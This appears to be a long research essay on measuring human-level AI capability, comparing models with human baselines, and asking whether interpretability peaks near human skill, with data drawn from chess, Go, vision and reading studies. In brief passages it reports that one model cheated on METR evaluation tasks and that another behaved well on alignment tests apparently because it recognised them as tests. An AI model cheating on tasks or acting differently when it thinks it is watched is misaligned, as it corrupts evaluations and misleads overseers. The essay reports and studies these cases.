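*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading model of human intelligence, and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both got zero for storing long-term memories.

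No ability can earn more than its 10%, so a system reaches 100% only by matching the adult on all ten. The choice of an arithmetic mean therefore affects only scores below 100%, but it affects them a lot. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) recalculates GPT-5's score from its ten abilities and gets 58 with the arithmetic mean, 16 with the geometric mean and 0 with the harmonic mean.

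Even the score of 16 is somewhat arbitrary. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaced the zero for memory storage with a tiny constant. A constant a thousand times smaller would have halved the result. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30%, its arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to more than 50.

The definition is clear about which people it refers to, but less clear about the conditions under which a system must perform well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

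### How uneven current models are

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on tasks that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The benchmark has 136 families of four closely related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Under a stricter rule, a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly four times each. The same five models passed 86% of families on average.

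Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. Some models were much more uneven than others. These are strict scores at each model's highest tested reasoning effort:

| Model | Mathematics and algorithms | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83% | 62% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 93% | 48% |

Extra reasoning helped much more on symbolic tasks than on visual ones. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55% to 98% in mathematics and algorithms, but only from 67% to 70% in vision.

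Models of the same generation far outperform most people in other areas. The best score on GPQA Diamond by late August 2026 was about 95%, compared with 81% for experts. Kelly and colleagues contrast the failures on their benchmark with recent achievements in mathematics, including OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem and a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

But *Humanity's First Exam* doesn't show that the best models are worse than people at simple tasks. Four people averaged 90.8% accuracy on the original prompt in each family, lower than the best models' accuracy on a single try. Nobody tested how consistently people answer. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance of answering each prompt correctly would get all four prompts in a family right only 68% of the time, even with one attempt at each.

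How the prompts were chosen complicates this comparison. Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of the four people solved its original prompt, which raised the human average. They also chose prompts that at least one of several earlier models had failed, which counted against models.

The order of difficulty is better evidence of a mismatch between people and models. Before the researchers removed prompts that people found hard, people scored 76% on mathematics and algorithms and 84% on vision. On the remaining prompts, models scored 98% and 83%. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so categories people found easier tended to be harder for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right.

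Other visual tests have found much larger gaps. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 17 kinds of task, such as counting the regions in an image. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Those models are older than the best ones in *Humanity's First Exam*, so the gap may have narrowed.

Current models also have weaknesses in open-ended work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's capability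 index.

### People on the Epoch index

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added human baselines to the Epoch Capabilities Index to place groups of people on the same scale as models.

A single capability index can compare people with models only if the same benchmarks are hard for both. Most people do very well on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI but score near chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. The index gives each benchmark only one difficulty, so it can't treat GPQA as harder for people and ARC-AGI as harder for models.

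The lab's first solution was to leave out the benchmarks that people find easy. That allowed a single ranking, but it removed many of the tasks on which people have an advantage. A later version kept those benchmarks and replaced the single axis with four. It fitted the models together with nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts. These were the results in late August 2026:

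| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and office tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unclear, because the best models hadn't taken these tests |

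The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did. It also gave several points at which models reach human level, instead of one. The best models had already passed even committees of experts on science, but the lab projected that they would not reach individual experts on fluid intelligence until spring 2027, or top performers until mid-2028.

These positions are uncertain because the lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. To get a stable answer, it had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models were worse than the average person on fluid intelligence but close to passing every human group on agentic capabilities.

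Measuring ability on four axes still requires a rule for combining them. In the lab's formula, strength on one axis can make up for weakness on another within the same benchmark. The lab also tried a formula in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation didn't converge. The lead in science may also reflect memory more than research ability. On a chemistry test in the data, experts scored 43% and the best model 81%, but the lab thinks such tests mainly reward broad recall.

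### Time horizons

METR's time horizon for a model is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long those tasks take people. No particular horizon counts as human-level.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the experts as skilled professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, most of whom attended highly ranked universities. But they are new to the project they work on, so METR compares them to new hires. People who already knew the code would often finish sooner, so using their times would give the model a shorter horizon.

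A single horizon can also hide uneven abilities. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

The estimates have become less precise as models have approached the limits of the tests. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

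METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and uses longer and more open-ended tasks. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of task that the best models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

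Scoring rules can matter more than any of these intervals. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks more often than any public model it had evaluated. R&D World reports that Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

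The human times are uncertain too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the times for 29% of METR's tasks are expert estimates rather than measurements from successful attempts. It also reports that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

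In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much the human times affect the results. If the people METR timed were faster or slower than usual by an amount typical of the differences between them, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. METR calculates each human time from successful attempts only, and including the failed ones raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how they compare with people.

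Even a precise horizon might not apply to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from the Epoch index with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison relies on converting index scores into horizons, so it isn't a direct test of METR's measurements. Some gap is still likely because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check most of the answers.

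### What a sound human baseline needs

The people in a baseline should do the same tasks as the model under similar conditions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, neither people nor models could use web search or code. The people could use pen and paper, and nobody who had written or reviewed a task could attempt it. A separate reviewer checked every human answer and attributed 244 of the 248 wrong ones to the person rather than a faulty question. Without that check, badly written questions would have lowered the apparent human level.

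The smaller the gap between human and model scores, the larger the human sample needs to be. *An Exam for Active Observers* had only three human participants, but they all scored above 94% and the best model scored below 11%, so a larger sample would hardly change the conclusion. The gap of about 7 points between people and GPT-6.2 Astra in *Humanity's First Exam* is much less secure. The people attempted only the original prompts, whereas the model's score covers all four prompts in each family.

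Researchers should also choose tasks without looking at how models perform. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which presents 2,876 visual questions, argues that a benchmark of human-level perception should establish what people can solve without reference to model results. If researchers select tasks because models fail them, the results can show that a weakness exists, but not how large it is across ordinary tasks.

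The baseline should include failures and the spread between people, as well as an average, and it should use similarly skilled people for easy and hard tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had used stronger experts on harder tasks. If METR did, the recorded times for the hardest tasks would be too short relative to the easier ones, which could distort even the doubling time.

### Does one reference point still work?

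One defence of a single human-level point is that abilities tend to go together. People who are good at one kind of mental task are usually good at others, and models' benchmark scores are correlated too. A composite score might therefore put human level in roughly the right place.

But correlation doesn't show that different skills pass the human level at the same time. Consider five invented models, measured on two skills relative to people at 1:

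| Model | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The skills are perfectly correlated, but the third model already surpasses people on skill A, while only the fifth matches them on skill B. To have a single crossing point, models would also need roughly the same balance of skills as people. *Humanity's First Exam* and the four-axis index both suggest that models have a different balance.

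A forecast may need only a rough marker of human level, but a rough marker works only for models at the extremes. GPT-2 is below educated adults on almost any test of reasoning or knowledge, and a model that beat the best experts at everything would be above human level by any rule. Current models are in between. On the lab's science axis, every model since 2023 is above the human baselines, but on fluid intelligence the best models may not pass top performers until 2028. A marker that spans five years of AI progress is too rough to show whether today's models are before or after a peak.

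Researchers can instead set a separate human level for each domain. A study of how a model recognises objects could compare it with people on that task, and a study of its arithmetic could use an arithmetic test. This also makes it easier to choose which people to compare the model with. Olah expected interpretability to fall because models' concepts would become alien to people, so the relevant people are those trying to understand them. A concept in a chess program might make sense to a grandmaster but not to a beginner.

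Some interpretability measures describe a whole model, such as the average score of explanations for its neurons. For these, a range of crossing points is more suitable. Suppose every skill of the model in the first example grows by 20% a year. Its crossing points would then be:

| Skill or rule | When it reaches the expert's level |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.6 years ago |
| Coding | 1.4 years ago |
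| Arithmetic mean | 3 months ago |
| Geometric mean | In 2 months |
| Visual perception | In 2.0 years |
| Planning | In 2.8 years |

The individual skills reach human level over a span of more than five years. The two averages reach it within about five months of each other, which makes human level look like a fairly precise point. A plot of interpretability could show the range across skills as a shaded band. If the band covers most of the models in the plot, almost any peak will fall inside it, so a peak there would be weak evidence that interpretability peaks at human level.

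## Does interpretability peak near human performance?

Human level is easier to identify for a single skill, such as chess, than across all abilities, so single skills can be used to test the right-hand half of Olah's curve, where interpretability peaks near human performance and then falls. A fair test needs models both below and above human skill, the same interpretability measure for every model, and a skill scale that includes people. Studies of board games, image recognition and reading come closest, but each fails to meet at least one of these requirements.

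Board games have the best scale. Chess and Go players gain and lose Elo points according to their results. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of about 0.76, whether the players are people or programs. But if a program has only played other versions of itself, its rating is weak evidence of how it would do against people.

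### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so it can't have copied human concepts from its training data. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for such concepts in the network as it learned. They took some concepts, such as king safety and piece mobility, from the chess engine Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more. They trained a linear probe for each concept at each of 20 layers, using versions of the network saved over the course of a million training steps.

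One of the concepts was Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, which the probes could hardly predict early in training. Their accuracy began to climb after about 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000, with an *R*² above 0.75. Many other concepts followed a similar path, and a second training run gave much the same results. AlphaZero was still improving quickly towards the end of that climb. The version at 128,000 steps was 123 to 152 Elo points stronger than the one at 64,000, depending on the openings they played.

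If human concepts fade once a system overtakes people, most of these scores should have fallen by the end of training, but most didn't. This counts against the simplest version of the decline hypothesis. However, the training axis doesn't show when the network reached human strength, so we can't tell which versions of the network were better than people.

It is also unclear which skill level to assign to a given version of AlphaZero. AlphaZero is superhuman when its network is combined with a search program that explores possible continuations. Without the search, the same network plays worse, but its internal activity in any given position is unchanged. The same interpretability score could therefore be plotted at either skill level.

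The probes also tested only for concepts that people already had. Suppose a network has 100 concepts, 90 of them familiar to people, and later has 300, with only the same 90 familiar. The probes would do equally well both times, although the share of familiar concepts would have fallen from 90% to 30%. Probe scores can therefore stay level while the number of unfamiliar concepts grows.

### Later layers are not stronger players

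A few concepts did become harder to read. In well-trained versions of AlphaZero, probes for threats and for the balance of material worked best in an early layer and much worse in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar drop in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Their probes recognised concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but typically only 50% to 65% by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the model becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable.

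But they compared layers of one finished network, and a later layer is only a later step in choosing a move. Another of their results points, if anything, in the opposite direction. The network is rated about 2750 in standard chess but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The most accurate type of probe did 4 to 11 percentage points worse on Chess960, so human concepts were harder to read in the game the network plays badly. This evidence is also weak, because the probes were trained only on standard chess.

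The layer a researcher examines can also matter when skill changes. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studies Maia-3, a network that imitates human players of different strengths. At higher skill settings, the network made more use of deeper attention layers, although its weights stayed the same. A comparison of weak and strong players should therefore search every layer. Maia-3 can't be used to test interpretability at superhuman skill, because it is designed to play like people.

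### A weaker and a stronger Go program

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) come closer to a fair test by applying the same probes to two Go programs of very different strength. The weaker program learned from human games and reached a rating of about 1900 on a public Go server. The stronger, ELF OpenGo, learned by reinforcement and resembles AlphaGo Zero.

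The researchers collected about 10,000 games with written comments. Some probes had to detect patterns on the board, such as a wall of stones. Others had to predict from the network's activity whether the commentator used a particular Go term. The scores below run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination.

| What the probe predicts | Weaker program | Stronger program |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns on the board (average) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
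| Go terms in comments (average) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "Joseki", a standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| "Ko", a repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Human terms were slightly easier to read in the stronger program, and the two programs' scores had a correlation of 0.97. The programs differ in design and in the information they receive about the board, which may explain the gap for "ko". ELF OpenGo's reported rating of over 5000 comes from self-play and is inflated, so the difference in strength between the programs is uncertain. Comparing two programs also can't show whether interpretability peaks between them, because it could rise well above both scores at some intermediate strength and then fall.

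In Tomlin and colleagues' experiment, the term "joseki" was just as easy to predict from the stronger program's activity as from the weaker one's, even though strong programs don't necessarily play like people. According to *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of AlphaZero in the board game Hex, AlphaZero used common human joseki while it was learning Go and later abandoned them, presumably for better moves.

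### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Olah hoped that people could learn a superhuman system's unfamiliar abstractions. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested that hope in chess. They searched for directions in AlphaZero's network activity that separated the continuations it chose from ones it rejected, and treated each direction as a candidate concept.

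They then tried to teach each candidate concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving that concept. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter kept only concepts that AlphaZero's own games captured better than human games did. It removed 27.1% of the remainder, so fewer than 20 in every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

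Four leading grandmasters, with ratings between 2600 and 2800, attempted puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Converted from percentages, their scores were:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
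| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, from a combined 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, but the numbers are small and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The study compares each player only with their own earlier score, so the grandmasters may have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues did control for this with the student networks, which improved much less when they trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

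The concepts were mostly unusual combinations of familiar ideas. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn move leaves a weakness that makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. Provoking a weakness is an old idea in human chess, and the grandmaster understood the plan after seeing it. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first, and afterwards solved two of four new ones.

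So people seem able to learn at least some of the AlphaZero concepts that are new to them. The study can't show what share, because its filters removed most candidates before any person saw them. Some of the removed candidates may have been useless or specific to a single position, and others may have been real concepts that are hard to teach. The pupils were also among the best players in the world, so the result may not extend to the engineers who would audit such a system.

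### Naming features without a list

Another approach is to extract a network's features and then ask people whether they make sense. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, did this for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source relative of AlphaZero that reaches grandmaster level without search. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce a layer's computation instead of its activity. Three chess players, rated from over 1000 to over 2100, scored each feature from 1 to 5 on how consistently it responded to the same kind of thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and single neurons 2.05.

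They also checked some of their interpretations against exact rules. A feature for the opponent's knights was active only on the squares those knights occupied. When a feature labelled as a checkmate threat by the opponent's queen was active, the rule held 67% of the time, but the feature responded to only 10% of the threats that fit the rule. Simple features therefore had much more reliable labels than tactical ones.

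The features also helped to explain a mistake. In a position where White can checkmate in one move, Leela gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and rated another move higher. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to features that put too much weight on a defensive pawn.

The study covers only one network, so it can't show a trend, but its method could be used to look for one. Researchers could save versions of a network throughout training, rate each version's play without search against human players, and train a transcoder of the same size on each. The same players could then score features from every version without knowing which version each came from. If the decline is real, consistency scores should fall among the versions that beat the best human players.

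### Inverted U-shaped curves in vision

Image classifiers show something like the peak in Olah's sketch, but in how closely they match people's judgments of image similarity, not in interpretability. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, trained 722 networks on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They used a dataset in which people had judged which of two distorted copies of an image patch was closer to the original. A network's choice was the copy that produced internal activity closer to that produced by the original.

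| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 64.3 |
| ResNet-6 | Within 20–40% | 69.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 52.0% | 68.5 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 66.3% | 67.2 |

The highest possible score is 73.9, because people don't always agree with one another. The networks' agreement with people peaked at accuracies between 20% and 40%, then declined. The drop in score from ResNet-6 to EfficientNet-B5 is about a fifth of the gap between an untrained network's score and the highest possible score. Kumar and colleagues found a similar trade-off whether they varied depth, width, training time or weight decay (a penalty on large weights), so it isn't specific to one way of improving a classifier.

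They don't report how accurately people classify such small images, so the peak can't be compared directly with human accuracy. It probably comes well before human level, since a network at the peak misclassifies most of the images.

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, measured a different kind of similarity, namely whether networks and people use the same parts of an image to recognise an object. In an online game, people had marked the parts they considered important. The researchers calculated which pixels most affected the answers of 84 networks and compared these with the parts people had marked. Agreement was highest for DenseNet121, at 38% of the agreement between people. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, reached only 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. *Sparks of Explainability*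 (2025) presents the same trade-off between accuracy and agreement with people.

This decline is avoidable. Fel and colleagues trained several networks to match the human maps as well as to classify the images, and these networks became both more human-like and more accurate. The trade-off among the other networks therefore comes from their training and isn't necessary for high accuracy.

### Reading times and the choice of axis

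People read predictable words faster, so researchers compare language models with human readers using surprisal, a model's loss on a single word. They predict reading times from simple facts such as word length, then add the model's surprisal and measure how much the prediction improves. This improvement is the model's fit to human reading.

Until about 2022, studies found that better language models fit reading times better. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found the opposite in 17 models from three families, with up to 66 billion parameters. The smallest model in each family fit best. Larger models underestimated how long people spend on nouns and adjectives, and especially names, probably because the models had learned facts that readers don't know.

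Part of the conflict came from the range of models that each group had studied. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, followed eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. They also trained eight smaller models, the largest of them the same size as the smallest Pythia. Their results look different on each capability axis:

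| Capability axis | Fit to human reading |
|---|---|
| Parameters, fully trained Pythia models | Falls steadily with size |
| Parameters, the eight smaller models at the end of training | Rises, then falls |
| Training tokens | Peaks at about 2 billion for most models |
| Training compute | Peaks at a different value for each size |
| Loss | Follows one curve for all sizes, rising and then falling as loss improves |

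The row for compute follows from the other results and the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Training on 2.1 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations for the smallest Pythia model and 1.5 × 10²⁰ for the largest, so the peaks would be spread over a factor of about 170 on a compute axis. Loss is the most useful axis here because models of different sizes with the same loss fit human reading about equally well. A plot of only the finished Pythia models would not show the peak.

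The peak might occur near human performance. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that fit declines because models now predict words much better than readers can. They attribute this advantage to the models' memory for both facts and earlier text. A model is likely to expect "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", while many readers wouldn't know the city. In support, they cite studies in which limiting a model's access to earlier words improved its fit.

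*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) confirms that people predict the next token less accurately than even a fairly small model, GPT-2-large, which has about 774 million parameters. But Oh and Schuler's curve doesn't show where people would be on the loss axis, so the peak could be some distance from human level. The peak is well above human level in amount of text, since Oh and Linzen estimate that a child has experienced at most 100 million words by the age of 12, about a twentieth of the 2 billion at the peak.

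The decline may also be limited to the models' final predictions. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) reads predictions from intermediate layers and finds that larger models' intermediate predictions fit human data at least as well as smaller models do. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) points out that this analysis selects the best layer for each dataset and measures the fit on the same data. Larger models usually have more layers, so they have more chances to fit well by luck. Choosing the layer on one set of readers and testing it on another would remove this advantage.

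### Does being human-like make a model interpretable?

The vision and reading studies measure likeness to people, not interpretability. The human brain, for example, is perfectly human-like but still largely unexplained. An *n*-gram model, by contrast, predicts the next word by counting how often it followed the previous few words in a body of text. Anyone can look up those counts, but Oh and Linzen report that such models fit reading times worse than neural networks do. Moving from an *n*-gram model to a small neural network therefore makes predictions more human-like and the mechanism much harder to inspect.

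A link between the two is still plausible, because if a model uses the same concepts as people, a researcher already has words for them and can recognise them in examples. McGrath and colleagues looked for human concepts for this reason, and thought a network without any would probably stay opaque. Fel and colleagues likewise expect more human-like vision models to be easier to interpret and predict.

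There is little evidence for that link. Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign of it in image models, but their nine models had such similar interpretability scores that the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The grandmaster study shows that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts. This weakens the link but doesn't remove it, because learning those concepts required expert pupils and careful teaching.

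Fel and colleagues' networks would allow a better test. They trained ResNet-50 and three other designs with and without the human maps, so the two networks in each pair share a design but differ in how human-like they are. Volunteers could use Colin and colleagues' clicking task to predict where features from both networks will be active. If the human-like versions consistently scored higher, the declines in likeness would become indirect evidence about interpretability. Training with the maps also raised accuracy, so the comparison would need another control, such as an ordinary network of the same design that matches the human-like one's accuracy.

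## Which measure best supports forecasts of model transparency?

Forecasts of how well people will understand future AI models usually describe capability in words, such as "AGI", or give only a date. Checking such a forecast requires numerical measures of capability and interpretability, and a way to predict the capability measure.

### What researchers have forecast

In 2019, Hubinger drew the oldest of these forecasts from Olah's sketch, that interpretability should be useful "all the way up to and including AGI" (artificial general intelligence). AGI here means human-level ability, so it is also hard to say when a model with uneven abilities has reached it. The post gave no date, and it presented auditing as promising only for models that aren't trying to deceive the tools.

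Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave dates for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay. Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would also "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. Only the bet is a forecast, and it covers 2030 to 2035. But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, which could be three to nine years before there is a reliable way to examine it. He described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, but he forecast interpretability by calendar date and gave a date for only one level of AI capability.

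Amodei also gave a rough idea of how much work remained. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, those features covered at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet.

Nanda answered a month later in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He expected that, without a major breakthrough, neither interpretability nor behavioural tests would provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. He hedged the forecast, calling the prediction of research progress "a highly questionable endeavour" and saying he couldn't reason well about what would happen once large numbers of AI systems did the research. The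 forecast divides capability only into before and after superintelligence.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had given up on fully reverse-engineering models, a goal that still felt "far out of reach". The team wrote that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, long chains of thought and models that act as agents. These obstacles tend to grow with capability, but they are separate quantities. A small model that runs for hours with many tools could be harder to explain than a large one that answers a single question.

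Leo Gao, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, replied four days later with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thought researchers could get to an interpretable GPT-1, and studying it would teach them a lot about making an interpretable GPT-2. He used model generation as his measure of capability. He gave no dates and acknowledged that full understanding might be impossible.

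Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a complete account of how models work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a concern that, as models become more capable, their outputs and written reasoning will reveal less about them. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's concern is the easiest of these forecasts to test, because it is about something measurable and includes the direction of change. However, Lindsey doesn't estimate how much monitorability will fall for a given gain in capability.

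Some of these forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because they are about different interpretability measures. Amodei's is about finding problems, while the DeepMind team's is about explaining everything. *A Pragmatic Vision* itself describes a case where people found a problem with little understanding of the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with that recognition from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. Amodei could win his bet through many results like this one even if the DeepMind team is right about reverse-engineering.

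### How errors build up

Forecasting model transparency involves predicting a capability score from a date, then predicting interpretability from that score.

Suppose that today's best model scores 170 on a capability index and 0.60 on some interpretability measure. A forecaster expects the index to rise by 14 points in a year, and past models suggest that each point lowers interpretability by 0.01. The forecast for next year is therefore 0.60 − 14 × 0.01 = 0.46. These are the invented errors in each step:

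| Source of error | Typical size | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's capability | 5 points | 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 |
| Interpretability lost per point | 0.004 | 14 × 0.004 = 0.056 |
| Scatter of single models around the trend | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the errors are independent, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.05² + 0.056² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.09

Two typical errors on either side of the 0.46 forecast give a range of 0.28 to 0.64. This includes today's score of 0.60, so the forecaster can't rule out that interpretability will stay the same. If the errors share a cause, they can reinforce one another and reach a combined 0.156. For example, a new training method might raise capability faster than expected and also change how much interpretability falls with each point of capability.

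Knowing next year's capability exactly would reduce the total error only from 0.09 to 0.075. The second link matters even more in a three-year forecast, where the error in the slope alone, over 42 points, is 42 × 0.004, or about 0.17. With these numbers, a forecaster would gain more from measuring interpretability on more models than from a better forecast of AI progress.

Forecasters can also project interpretability directly from the date, without using capability. The two methods give the same answer when progress is steady but differ when the pace changes. If the index rose by 28 points in the year instead of 14, the forecast based on capability would give 0.32 as soon as the new score was known, while the forecast based on the date would still give 0.46. Using capability is better only if interpretability depends on it, rather than on something else that changes over time.

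### From a date to a capability score

Training compute is the easiest measure to project, since large training runs need chips and power that companies must arrange in advance. According to its *Epoch impact report 2025*, Epoch AI extended trends in compute, power and data to 2030 for a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, and judged that each potential bottleneck could probably be overcome.

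A forecaster could predict raw compute perfectly and still have little idea how capable the resulting model would be. If raw compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic progress makes each operation 2 to 50 times as effective each year (the range in Epoch AI's essay on the subject), effective compute grows between 10-fold and 250-fold a year. Over three years, the total increase would be between 1,000-fold and almost 16 million-fold.

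The Epoch Capabilities Index includes the effects of better algorithms, and it has a measured trend. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted straight lines through the models that had set a new record on release. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the record has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. Epoch AI also forecast the score of the next record-setting model at each date. For 12 November 2026, it expected 168.0, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1.

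Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, raised the record to 174, according to the website Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data. That score is at the top of the forecast interval, and the trend line would not have reached it until about April 2027. The last record in Epoch AI's fit dates from June, so a forecast of only five months was wrong by about five months of progress. One high score doesn't prove that progress has sped up. Epoch AI also refits the index as new data arrive, so the forecast and the result may not be on exactly the same scale.

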